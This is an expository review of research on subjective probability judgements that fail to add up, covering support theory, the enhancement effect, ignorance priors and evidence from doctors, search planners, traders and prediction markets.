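Support theory requires a residual weight of at most 1 but does not predict its exact value, so a T of 1.1 and a T of 1.9 are equally consistent with it. The local weights are even less constrained. With five outcomes and six groups, the Oscar experiment produces 24 average judgements that can vary freely, and the researchers use them to calculate 24 unknowns (four supports and twenty weights), so almost any set of answers would yield a solution. Brenner and Koehler acknowledge that the patterns they looked for among the weights are not direct tests of support theory. They compare their work to measuring the shape of a utility function, which describes how much people value different amounts of money, within a theory that already assumes such a function exists.

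Independent ratings of evidence narrow this freedom if the ratings track support. Because support cannot be observed, *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* sets out explicit assumptions connecting it to the ratings. A more demanding approach is to predict support from what a person has learned. In *An Evidential Support Accumulation Model of Subjective Probability*, Koehler, White and Grondin (2003) built a model in which people learn from experience how often each cue accompanies each outcome. Given a new pattern of cues, people assess what each cue implies separately and add up the results, giving more weight to present cues than to absent ones. When an experimenter controls which cues people see during training, the model can predict support before anyone has judged a probability.

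## Experiments that add up judgements over every possible outcome

Support theory predicts that T will be at least 1 when there are three or more possible outcomes. To test this, experimenters ask how likely each outcome is, for example that a student majors in economics rather than some other social science, and add up the answers to get T. People who notice the full set can lower their answers to make them add up to 100%, so many experimenters scatter the questions or give each person only some of them.

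### Four majors and one course

Koehler and colleagues first fitted their discounting rule to an experiment on college majors. The 115 participants judged how likely a student was to major in each of four social sciences, with a course as the only clue. Each participant judged all four majors for each of four courses, circling a multiple of 5% on a scale from 0% to 100%.

The sixteen questions were not grouped by course, and the student's name changed from one major to the next. Someone who gave one statistics student a 60% chance of majoring in economics was asked about a different statistics student in the psychology question, and so had no obvious reason to leave only 40% for the other majors. The instructions did point out that a 35% chance of one major means a 65% chance of some other major, so participants knew what each answer implied for the residual. But nothing prompted them to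 compare their answers across questions.

| Course | Economics | Political science | Psychology | Sociology | T | Average relatedness to the four majors (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 2.18 | 7.3 |
| Western civilization | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.96 | 6.5 |
| French literature | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 2.8 |
| Modern physics | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 2.0 |

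The judged probabilities added up to more than 1 for all but 7 of the 115 people. The total was well above 1 even for physics, which has little to do with any of the majors.

T also rises from physics to statistics, in the same order as a separate group's relatedness ratings. Estimates for all four majors were higher with the statistics course than with the physics course. Koehler and colleagues use the term *enhancement effect* for this rise in the total of the judged probabilities when the evidence fits all the hypotheses.

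To see why this is a mistake, suppose that 80% of the students in each major take statistics. Learning that Greg took it then gives no information about his major, so the four probabilities should not change. If economics students take statistics more often than the others do, the probability that Greg majors in economics should rise, and the combined probability of the other majors should fall by the same amount.

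### Percentages of students, and the reverse question

In a second experiment, 170 undergraduates judged either the probability that one student had a given major or the percentage of social science students in the course who had it. Each person answered four questions, one for each major. Two were about statistics students and two were about French literature students, so T combines answers from different people.

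For statistics, T was 1.87 with probabilities and 1.61 with percentages. For French literature, it was 1.57 and 1.11. Asking for percentages removed most of the excess over 1 for French literature but less than a third of it for statistics. The difference between the courses was larger for percentages (0.50) than for probabilities (0.30), so the enhancement effect does not depend on thinking about a single student.

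However, participants might have misunderstood the question. "How likely is a statistics student to major in economics?" is easy to confuse with "How likely is an economics major to take statistics?" Answers to the reverse question need not add up to 1. If 90% of the students in every major take statistics, the four answers sum to 3.6. People who answered the reverse question would therefore give high totals for popular courses and low totals for unpopular ones, much as the participants did.

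Koehler and colleagues put the reverse question to 35 other students. For all four majors, these students gave higher answers than the original judgements for the two popular courses, statistics and Western civilization, and lower answers for the two unpopular ones, French literature and physics. If the original participants had completely confused the two questions, their totals would therefore have been higher than they were for the popular courses and lower for the unpopular ones. The researchers accept that some participants may have mixed up the questions, and that this may have contributed to the effect.

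### Adding evidence

The first two experiments compared different clues, but in a fourth, 182 undergraduates judged the majors of two students, Greg and Lisa, from a single course and then again after learning more about them. Some of the added descriptions gave details that suited social scientists in general, such as a statistics class and a subscription to *Time* magazine. Others gave details that each suited a different major, such as a class on comparative government and a job at an investment bank. Each participant judged only two of the four majors for each student. The alternative to each major was "another social science" for 151 participants, while the other 31 saw the three remaining majors listed.

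| Student and evidence | T, alternative packed | T, alternative listed |
|---|---|---|
| Greg, one course | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| Greg, with details suiting all majors | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Greg, with details each suiting one major | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Lisa, one course | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Lisa, with details suiting all majors | 1.63 | 1.35 |
| Lisa, with details each suiting one major | 1.70 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of detail raised the total, T. Listing the other majors lowered T and weakened the enhancement effect, but every total stayed well above 1.

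The details meant to suit every major led people to lower some estimates. When the alternative was packed, Greg's estimated chance of majoring in psychology fell from 0.40 to 0.25, and Lisa's fell from 0.50 to 0.30. The total still rose because other estimates increased by more than these fell.

These results also make the confusion explanation less likely. An economics major is less likely to have taken a logic course, taken a government class and worked at a bank than to have taken the logic course alone. Someone who mistakenly answered the reverse question, but reasoned correctly about it, would therefore have given lower estimates after reading more details. For the same reason, the support for a hypothesis cannot simply be the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

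The last experiment used crime stories, in which every suspect can look guiltier as the plot develops. Sixty participants from the first experiment read about an embezzlement and a murder, the latter adapted from P. D. James's novel *Devices and Desires*. Each case had four suspects, exactly one of whom was guilty. Participants read about all four but judged only two. They made their judgements after a short introduction and again after a second text that strengthened the motives and, in the murder case, cast doubt on some of the alibis.

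T rose from 1.67 to 1.94 for the embezzlement and from 1.43 to 1.81 for the murder. In the murder case, the second text gave one suspect, an artist, an alibi, and the estimated probability of the artist's guilt fell from 0.37 to 0.30. The estimates for the other three suspects rose by a combined 45 percentage points, when they would have risen by only 7 if T had stayed fixed.

A 1985 study by Robinson and Hastie, which Koehler and colleagues review, suggests how this happens. Participants judged every suspect's probability of guilt after each clue in a crime story, and they tended to revise the figure only for the suspect whom the clue implicated. The probabilities added up to about 1.5 with no incriminating clues, 2.5 with two and 4.3 with four. Clues suggesting innocence lowered the total. Participants could have noticed that their figures conflicted, since each had given one for every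 suspect.

The total, T, seems to depend on how many outcomes the evidence supports, and not on how much evidence there is. In a 1988 experiment by Peterson and Pitz, people judged how likely a baseball team was to finish a season in each of three ranges of wins. T was 1.26 when they had one statistic about the team, 1.61 with two and 1.86 with three, but the extra statistics raised T only when they conflicted, as when a team had good batting and poor pitching. Koehler found much the same in an unpublished study of people who had learned to diagnose three invented strains of flu. T averaged 1.28 when the symptoms suggested two or more strains, and 1.07 when they suggested one strain or none in particular.

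### Sums for two outcomes

When there are only two possible outcomes, people's probability judgements total close to 100%, which is evidence against a general tendency to overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about. If people added 10 percentage points to each outcome they were asked about, their judgements of four outcomes would total 140%, which is in the range that experiments find, but their judgements of two would total 120% rather than about 100%.

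In one of the larger tests, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) asked participants to judge 300 general-knowledge statements in two opposite versions, such as "The Monroe Doctrine was proclaimed before the Republican Party was founded" and the same statement with the order reversed. The two versions came in separate sessions, so participants could not easily match their answers. On average across the 300 items, the judgements of the two versions added up to almost exactly 1, whether people answered in numbers or in words that the researchers converted to numbers.

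This is good evidence against a fixed bonus for the focal outcome, but an average over 300 items could be near 100% even if the totals were 120% on some items and 80% on others. Inconsistent judgements were also unlikely with these statements, because anything a person remembers in favour of one order of events counts directly against the other.

People's probabilities for two exclusive outcomes can add up to more or less than 1 when they have learned about each outcome separately. In a 1998 study by McKenzie, participants learned the symptoms of two invented diseases. One group learned which of the two diseases each symptom indicated. The other group learned whether or not each symptom indicated the first disease, and likewise for the second. Both groups then judged how likely each disease was for patients who had exactly one of them. The first group's totals were close to 1. The second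 group's totals tended to be above 1 for patients with symptoms of both diseases and below 1 for patients with symptoms of neither.

Totals of 1 for two outcomes do not rule out a pull towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that people start with coherent probabilities but report a figure some fraction λ of the way from each one to 50%. With n outcomes, their total is

T = (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × n/2 = 1 + λ(n − 2)/2.

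For two outcomes, T is 1 for any λ, because the pull raises the judged probability of the less likely outcome by as much as it lowers that of the more likely one. For four outcomes, T is 1 + λ, so a moderate pull could explain many of the totals in the college-major experiments.

A pull towards 50% cannot explain all of these totals. Even if people answered 50% to every question, the total for four majors would be only 2, and the total for the statistics course was 2.18. The formula also gives the same total for every course, unless λ changes with the evidence. The pull may therefore add to the excess, but the enhancement effect needs a further explanation.

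### Numbers that add up and certainty that does not

In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Paul Windschitl used two experiments to test whether people's probability judgements for the two possible outcomes add up to 100% partly because they are made on a percentage scale.

In the first experiment, 440 students read four scenarios and judged how likely each possible outcome was. Half used a scale of eleven percentages and half a scale of eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain". One scenario described the two remaining candidates for a political award. It had a strong version, in which both looked like natural winners, and a weak version, in which neither did. If certainty in one candidate falls as certainty in the other rises, the two answers should have the same sum in both versions.

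Windschitl scored each answer from 0 to 10, so that a sum of 10 on the percentage scale means 100%.

| Scenario | Outcomes | Percentages: weak, strong | Phrases: weak, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political award | 2 | 9.9, 10.5 | 10.3, 12.4 |
| Lawyer or engineer | 2 | 10.0, 10.5 | 11.3, 12.0 |
| Senate race | 3 | 11.5, 12.6 | 16.9, 19.2 |
| Crime suspects | 4 | 13.2, 13.2 | 19.4, 21.5 |

The increase in the sum for the award from the weak version to the strong one shows that people could be more certain of one candidate without becoming correspondingly less certain of the other. The sum of 12.4 cannot be called too high on its own, because "fairly likely" has no fixed numerical value. Sums of phrases rose in all four scenarios and in a follow-up story with two suspects (from 10.2 to 12.0).

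The claim that percentages hide this pattern has less support. With two outcomes, the increase was significantly larger for phrases than for percentages in the award scenario, but not in the one about a lawyer or engineer. Percentages also showed a small, reliable increase in both scenarios. With the four suspects, percentages showed no increase, perhaps because each participant judged all the suspects together. This result is an exception to the enhancement effect.

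The second experiment used bets. Windschitl asked 372 students to imagine two boxes of personal descriptions. One box held only descriptions of journalists and politicians, and Sally's description, drawn from it, suited both jobs. The other held only descriptions of librarians and elementary school teachers. Pat, whose description was drawn from that box, was a rock climber who played bass in a band and didn't seem much like either. Half the students chose whether to bet five imaginary dollars on "Sally is a politician" or "Pat is an elementary school teacher". The other half chose between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian".

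Sally is either a politician or a journalist, and Pat is either a teacher or a librarian. By complementarity, someone who thinks Sally is more likely to be a politician than Pat is to be a teacher must also think Sally is less likely to be a journalist than Pat is to be a librarian. If people prefer to bet on Sally in one pair, they should therefore prefer Pat equally in the other, and Sally should get half of the bets overall. Among students who bet before doing anything else, she got 61% in the first pair and 80% in the second, or 70% overall. Both of her possible jobs seemed likely, and people apparently gave too little thought to the fact that the more likely one was, the less likely the other had to be.

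Students who first gave percentages for all four statements chose Sally only 57.5% of the time. The change was clearest among those whose percentages for each person added up to exactly 100%, and who therefore understood that the two jobs were exclusive. In this group, 64% of those who bet first chose Sally, compared with 50% of those who gave percentages first.

The simpler explanation is that asking for numbers changed how people thought about the choice. People may instead prefer to bet on a person whose description gives them something to go on, without being more certain of winning, but that preference should have persisted even when they answered the percentage questions, and it disappeared in the group with exact totals. This evidence suggests that binary complementarity holds reliably for numerical answers but much less reliably for the judgements behind everyday decisions, which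 people rarely put into numbers.

*The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* reports that people sometimes treat support for one hypothesis as evidence against another when they should not, which is the opposite of the error in Windschitl's experiments. Participants in three experiments assumed that evidence which two competing causes predicted equally well supported neither of them. That is correct only if exactly one of the two causes must be true.

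### More outcomes, larger totals

The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen collected some of the largest totals on record. In a study published in 1988, 31 students judged the chance that each of 20 countries would win the European Song Contest. Their average answer was 27.7% per country, which makes an average total of about 554%. Only three students gave figures that totalled 100%.

Norwegian television later repeated the exercise with pop musicians, disc jockeys and other music professionals. According to Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen (2014), in *Format dependent probabilities*, the host, a mathematician, added up the 2009 panel's figures on a blackboard in front of them. The four panellists' totals were 295%, 560%, 790% and 975%. The next year, a new panel of four judged 25 songs, and their totals ranged from 186% to 1,301%, although the list left out some competing countries.

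Riege and colleagues also ran an experiment with smaller sets of outcomes. Thirty students in Oslo answered ten questions, such as which of five months would have the most sunny days, and could see all the possible outcomes as they answered. Half of them picked each answer from a printed scale of percentages, and the other half came up with their own numbers.

| Judgement | Outcomes | T | Average answer per outcome | Average if T were 1 |
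|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo questions, own numbers | 4 | 1.21 | 30% | 25% |
| Oslo questions, own numbers | 5 | 1.23 | 25% | 20% |
| Oslo questions, printed scale | 4 | 1.55 | 39% | 25% |
| Oslo questions, printed scale | 5 | 1.93 | 39% | 20% |
| Song contest, students | 20 | 5.54 | 28% | 5% |
| Song contest, 2009 panel | 20 | 6.55 | 33% | 5% |
| Song contest, 2010 panel | 25 | 7.85 | 31% | 4% |

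Totals grow with the number of outcomes because people do not lower their answers enough when there are more outcomes. Students who used the printed scale gave an average of 39% whether there were four outcomes or five. Those who thought of their own numbers gave lower answers when there were five, and their totals hardly changed. The four-outcome and five-outcome questions were about different subjects, so this comparison is rough. In the song contest, people seem to have judged each song on its merits and paid little attention to the number of competitors.

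Riege and Teigen (2013), in *Additivity neglect in probability estimates*, had already found that people's answers were less likely to add up to 100% when they used a printed scale than when they wrote down their own numbers. In the Oslo experiment, the answers added up to 100% on 15% of the questions with the scale and 53% without it. An eye tracker showed that students who thought of their own numbers looked back at outcomes they had already inspected about 44 times per question, almost twice as often as those with the scale, which suggests that they were comparing the outcomes. Looking back more often may have helped them reach 100%, or they may have looked back because they were already trying to reach it.

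Most of the Oslo students gave answers that added up to 100% for a lottery and a throw of dice, where they could work out the chances, so ignorance of the additivity rule is not the main problem. After the experiment, several said they had not been sure whether the rule applied to the other questions.

The participants who judged college majors from a single course also circled their answers on a printed scale. The scale may well have made their totals, 1.42 for physics and 2.18 for statistics, higher than they would have been if participants had chosen their own numbers. It is less likely to explain the difference between the two courses, since participants used the same scale for both.

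## Evidence from professionals, bets and market prices

Doctors judge uncertain cases for a living, unlike students guessing a stranger's major, who have little knowledge to draw on and lose nothing by a bad answer. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old retired farmer with an acute heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four prognoses, chosen at random.

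| Prognosis | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only about 13 physicians judged each prognosis, so the total is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (134% to 194%) is far above 100%. All four averages also exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature.

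Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since no doctor overlooks the possibility that a patient will live for another five years. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other prognoses, so they had less reason to take the question as a hint that the prognosis it named was likely. Medical students' estimates of survival and death in hospital for the same patient summed to 99%, which suggests that the doctors did not simply inflate every probability they judged.

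Redelmeier and colleagues also looked for an effect on treatment. They told 148 medical students about a journalist with lupus who was taking steroids and had a fever and a headache. Half the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a list that added four serious conditions, among them a brain infection and bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% thought a brain scan was advisable, compared with 32% in the second.

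Nobody in this experiment had to state a probability, so the difference can't come from how people use a percentage scale. But the hint objection is stronger here than for the heart attack, because a student could take the longer list as a clue to the diagnosis.

### Search planners

When someone goes missing in the woods, planners divide the search area into segments. Each planner estimates the probability that the person is in each segment and the probability that the person is outside the area, and the team uses the averages to decide where to look first. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) gave a map and a story about a lost deer hunter to 32 men who were trained in this method and had worked as planners on an average of 26 searches.

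All of them first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the search area and how likely to be outside it. Half then judged how likely he was to be in each of five segments inside the area, while the others judged how likely he was to have left the area at each of five places. Finally, everyone judged "inside" and "outside" again.

| What the planners broke up | First estimate of the whole | Sum of the five parts | Later estimate of the whole |
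|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the search area | 82% | 107% | 85% |
| Outside the search area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their own first estimate for the whole. Each of these planners contradicted themselves in answers given a few minutes apart.

The result for the exits is less clear than its size suggests. The interviewer asked planners to consider the possibility that the hunter had left through a particular exit, and then asked how probable this was. A planner who assumed that he had left would divide 100% among the exits instead of 19%. The question about the segments is harder to misread in this way, and it still produced an excess of 25 percentage points.

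Planners barely changed their estimate of the whole event after judging its parts. Those who had just given the exits a total of 72% raised their estimate for "outside" by only about 3 points. This change differed reliably from the slight fall in the other group's estimate for "outside", but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the event they had broken into parts.

Hill found no sign that experience helped. Planners who had worked on 15 or more searches had an average excess of 42 points, compared with 36 for those who had worked on 10 or fewer. With 16 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

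An error in these figures can delay a rescue. According to Hill, when searchers take too long to find someone, the most common reason is that the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended it soon enough. After each failed search, the planners use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of "outside". If a search has a 50% chance of finding a person who is in the area, two failed searches of the whole area raise an initial 20% for "outside" to 50%. They raise an initial 10% only to 31%, so the planners would be slower to look elsewhere.

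### When the answers must total 100%

If people must divide 100% among the possibilities, T cannot exceed 1, but the bias still makes their answers depend on how the experimenter divides the list.

The classic demonstration is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Another group saw the tree with three branches missing.

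People who saw the shorter tree should have put all the cars from the missing branches in "all other problems". For example, if people with the full tree put 40 cars in those three branches and 6 in "all other problems", people with the shorter tree should put 46 in "all other problems". Experienced mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people who were not mechanics fell further short.

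Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, but adding detail within the branches had little effect. This fits Narens's conclusion that asking separate questions has more effect than listing examples.

Doctors' probability judgements also depend on which diagnoses are listed. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford to judge the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. They told the doctors that she had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. Half of the doctors were given gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

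With the short list, "none of the above" received an average of 50%. With the long list, the possibilities covered by that answer received a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16% for the same patient. A doctor using the short list would therefore be nearly twice as confident in gastroenteritis as one using the long list, yet either doctor's probabilities would add up correctly.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing cars:

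- People may fail to think of causes that the tree omits.
- They may be unsure where a cause belongs. Someone who sees no battery branch could sensibly count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, in which case the shortfall in "all other problems" is not an error.
- They may trust the tree, and assume that whoever drew it would not have left out anything important.

### Starting from equal shares

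Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that explanations like these do not fully account for the bias. They propose that people start by assigning every listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The equal starting point is called an *ignorance prior* because someone with no relevant knowledge might choose it.

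If an event covers k of the n possibilities that a person has in mind, the account gives

answer = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × k/n,

where "belief" is the probability the person would give after adjusting fully, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the starting point remains.

A person with no knowledge has λ = 1. If asked separately about each of four outcomes, this person sees two possibilities each time ("this one" and "something else") and answers 1/2, so T = 2. With only two outcomes, the same answers give T = 1. T is also 1 if the person divides 100% equally among all four outcomes. The account can therefore explain large totals, binary complementarity and dependence on the list with one assumption. It also gives a reason for the pull towards 50% that could raise totals in the experiments with college majors.

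Wording alone can change which possibilities people have in mind. The question "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so splitting the probability equally gives Sunday 1/2. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. Ding and Feldman used such pairs of questions in their replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's work, with about 300 people answering each version.

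| Event | Equal share, by wording | Average answer, by wording | Shift in answers as a share of the shift in equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50%, 14% | 32%, 27% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team league | 50%, 14% | 28%, 25% | 8% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 20%, 18% | 4% |
| The warmest day next week is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% | 47% |
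| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs sought by 100 people | 50%, 10% | 60%, 48% | 31% |

The weekday question is the most informative. Here the wording that suggests seven days has the higher equal share (5/7), and it produced the higher answers. If people generally gave higher numbers to "will it happen?" questions, that wording would have produced the lower answers.

The estimates of λ in the last column assume that the wording completely determines what people have in mind, which it does not. About a third of those who read the two-way version of the Sunday question still answered within 5 points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the seven days anyway. The true λ may therefore be larger than these estimates. The difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for Michigan was weak.

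A uniform pull towards equal shares cannot explain all of the doctors' judgements. In the heart-attack study, the physicians gave 55% to one prognosis and 69% to another that excluded it. A pull towards 50% would have lowered both figures, so the underlying beliefs would have to be even higher, but coherent beliefs cannot give two exclusive outcomes more than 50% each. The groups were small, and the pull may have varied from one doctor to another.

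The diagnoses fit better, though not perfectly. An equal split would give gastroenteritis 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, very close to the doctors' 31% and 16%. Ectopic pregnancy has the same equal shares, so a uniform pull toward them should have lowered its probability by as many points, but it fell only from 19% to 15%. This is perhaps because the doctors saw appendicitis, one of the added diagnoses, as a closer alternative to gastroenteritis than to ectopic pregnancy.

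### What knowledge changes

If the bias comes from adjusting too little, people who know more about the subject should adjust further. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as knowledge increased. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more were more accurate and less biased when judging fault trees, but still did not adjust completely when branches were missing. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives this pattern from a model in which people combine an even-handed starting belief with a limited number of remembered or imagined cases, and rely more on the starting belief when they have fewer cases.

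Someone can know a lot about probability without knowing much about the subject they are judging. In the last of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, a profession that helps organisations put probabilities on uncertain events. These experts are among the people most likely to know that the layout of a question should not affect the answer. The same distinction helps make sense of the search planners' results, since even a planner with a long career in searching does not know which way a particular hunter went.

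Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors unpack broad categories and compare diagnoses at similar levels of detail. Hill suggests that planners consider the ways out of the search area before they judge the segments inside it. Both proposals should help when people have neglected the residual. But if the equal-shares account is right and each item added to a list gets its own share of probability, a long enough list of exits will make "outside" look likely wherever the hunter is. Hill recognises this danger and suggests, as a compromise, that half the planners subdivide the inside and half the outside.

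### Options traders and a bet on IBM

Traders lose money when they misprice events, so habits of judgement that persist among them do so despite some losses. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked professional options traders to price gambles whose chances they knew and gambles whose payoffs depended on the future prices of certain stocks.

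The traders priced gambles with known chances at their expected value, such as $30 for a 30% chance of $100. Most people's prices also depend on how they feel about risk, so a low price need not mean that they think the event is unlikely. The traders' other prices are therefore unusually easy to interpret. A price of $40 for a gamble that pays $100 if a stock event happens suggests a judged probability of about 40%.

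The prices for the stock gambles were not additive. An event affected the price more when it turned an impossible win into a possible one, or a possible win into a certain one, than when it merely made a possible win more likely. Suppose a stock can finish in a low, middle or high range, and a trader prices tickets that pay $100 as follows (the figures are invented):

| The ticket pays if the stock finishes in | Price | Added by the latest range |
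|---|---|---|
| No range | $0 | |
| Low | $40 | $40 |
| Low or middle | $60 | $20 |
| Low, middle or high | $100 | $40 |

If every single range is worth $40 and every pair $60, separate tickets on two ranges cost $80, which is $20 more than one ticket covering both. Separate tickets on all three ranges cost $120 and are certain to pay only $100. A ticket on one range plus a ticket covering the other two costs $100, as binary complementarity requires. Fox and colleagues attribute the traders' pattern to subadditive judgements of probability. The traders handled known chances correctly, so a general distortion in how they use probabilities would not explain it.

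The equal-shares formula gives these invented prices if the trader believes each range has a probability of 1/3 and λ is 0.4. A single range then gets 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.40, and a pair gets 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60. The starting point contributes 0.20 to both prices, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference of 0.20 is the trader's probability for the added range multiplied by 1 − λ. Analysts can therefore rescale such differences to sum to 1, which here recovers the 1/3 for each range. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* explores this property as a way to reduce dependence on the list. The property holds only for "interior" events, those that are neither impossible nor certain, because people do not shift answers of 0 and 1 towards an equal share.

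Evidence that a change of wording can alter a bet is weaker. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one stock rose more that day than any of the other 29 in the Dow Jones index, and paid some of them according to their choices. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 23% took the gamble, compared with 11% when it suggested thirty. In Ding and Feldman's replication, which had a much larger sample, the figures were 21% and 24%. This suggests that the original difference, from 144 people, may have been partly due to chance. The replication paid everyone a fixed amount, so it does not test whether real money removes the effect.

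### Prediction markets and racetracks

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a fixed sum if a given event happens, and the price of a ticket that pays $1 serves as a probability. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer used such markets in 2013 to test whether trading stops probabilities from depending on how a list divides the possibilities. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes their four sets of data.

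In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded tickets on future stock prices, sports results and the weather. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges. One trading group had separate tickets for the two lowest ranges and a single ticket for the two highest. The other group had the reverse. Each of these two pairs was therefore sold as one ticket ("packed") in one market and as two tickets ("unpacked") in the other.

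In one market, tickets on the temperature in Münster traded at an average of 35.4 cents for 20 to 23.9°C and 49.6 cents for 24°C or more, a total of 85 cents. In the other market, a single ticket for 20°C or more traded at 70.7 cents. Across events of each type, the separate tickets together cost more than the single ticket by an average of 26.7 cents for finance, 22.9 for sports and 14.9 for weather.

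These gaps are large. Traders who knew nothing and valued the three tickets equally would pay 67 cents for two tickets and 33 cents for one, a gap of about 33 cents. The gaps in the financial markets reached most of that amount. The gap for weather may be smaller because people in Münster know what their own summers are like, though the events also differed in other ways.

A trader with access to both weather markets could have bought the combined ticket for 70.7 cents, sold the two separate tickets for a total of 85 cents and kept 14.3 cents whatever the temperature. This is the Dutch book from the causes-of-death example, but with real tickets. No one could make this trade because each group traded in only one market. When the combined and separate tickets are sold in the same market, such trades should bring the combined ticket's price and the total price of the separate tickets closer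 together. Similar trades should keep the total price of a full set of tickets close to $1. Trading can therefore make prices additive within a market without removing the bias that makes prices differ between separate markets.

More time did not eliminate the bias either. In the second data set, 456 people played a game lasting several weeks, in which they bet on the number of wins by basketball teams in the NBA playoffs and the number of goals by football teams at the World Cup. Players' own probability judgements for separate ranges added up to more than the judgements for the same ranges combined, by a median of 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football.

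The third set consisted of 153 markets on economic statistics, with well-informed traders at major financial institutions, according to *Psychology influences markets, research confirms* (2013). Prices predicted the statistics adequately but were too close to equal across the ranges on offer. The traders' knowledge therefore did not entirely overcome their tendency to start from equal odds for each range.

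The last and largest data set covered 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001, according to Caltech. At a racetrack, the bets go into a common pool that the winners share, so each horse's share of the money acts as its price. These shares must total 100%, which rules out an excess but not a pull towards equality. Bettors have long been known to put too much money on horses with little chance, and there are several explanations for this. A pull towards equal shares also predicts that this bias will be larger in smaller races, because an equal share is 20% in a race with five horses and about 8% in a race with twelve. If λ is 0.1, a horse with a true chance of 2% would attract 3.8% of the money in the small race and 2.6% in the large one. Sonnemann and colleagues found this pattern in the bets, which implied higher chances for long shots when fewer horses ran.

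Traders cannot correct such a pull without risk in a market with only one set of tickets, because the prices already add up and there is nothing to buy in one form and sell in another. A trader who thinks a range is too expensive can only sell it and wait for the result, risking a loss if the figure falls in that range.

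## Experiments in which the parts add up to less than the whole

Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that the judged probabilities of two outcomes, one of which was certain to be true, typically added up to about 0.90 (*Superadditive Probability Judgment*, 1999). These judgements were superadditive because their total was less than the whole's probability of 1. Neither support theory nor a pull towards equal shares allows this, since both imply a total of 1 for two outcomes.

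Psychologists also call judgements superadditive when people give a category a lower probability after the question lists some of its members. This result does not conflict with the excesses found for causes of death, because the same people might still give the listed members probabilities that add up to a large total if asked about them one at a time.

### Hard questions with two possible answers

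Macchi and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions that hardly anyone could answer. Narens gives an example in *A theory of belief* (2003). Some participants read that gasoline and alcohol have different freezing points, and judged the probability that gasoline's is higher. Others judged the probability that alcohol's is higher. Saying that the freezing points differ rules out a tie. If a tie were possible, the two answers could coherently add up to less than 1.

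Ignorance alone does not explain the shortfall, since someone with no idea could answer 50% to either question. Macchi and colleagues suggested that people thought mainly about the possibility named in the question, found little evidence for it and gave a low figure, overlooking that they had just as little evidence for the other possibility. Windschitl's students made the opposite mistake when they bet on Sally, because both of her possible jobs seemed likely.

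A follow-up study tested this explanation with questions that first stated that either gasoline or alcohol had the higher freezing point, then asked for the same probability as before. The typical total rose to about 1.01. The added statement gave participants no new information about freezing points, so its effect is good evidence that attention matters. A general reluctance to give high numbers should have lowered the total under both wordings. Random error is also an unlikely cause, since in Costello and Watts's noise model the errors for an event and its complement cancel out on average.

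According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, a numerical scale draws attention to the alternative. The freezing-point answers were numerical, yet they added up to less than the whole until the question mentioned both possibilities, so that attention is evidently not always enough.

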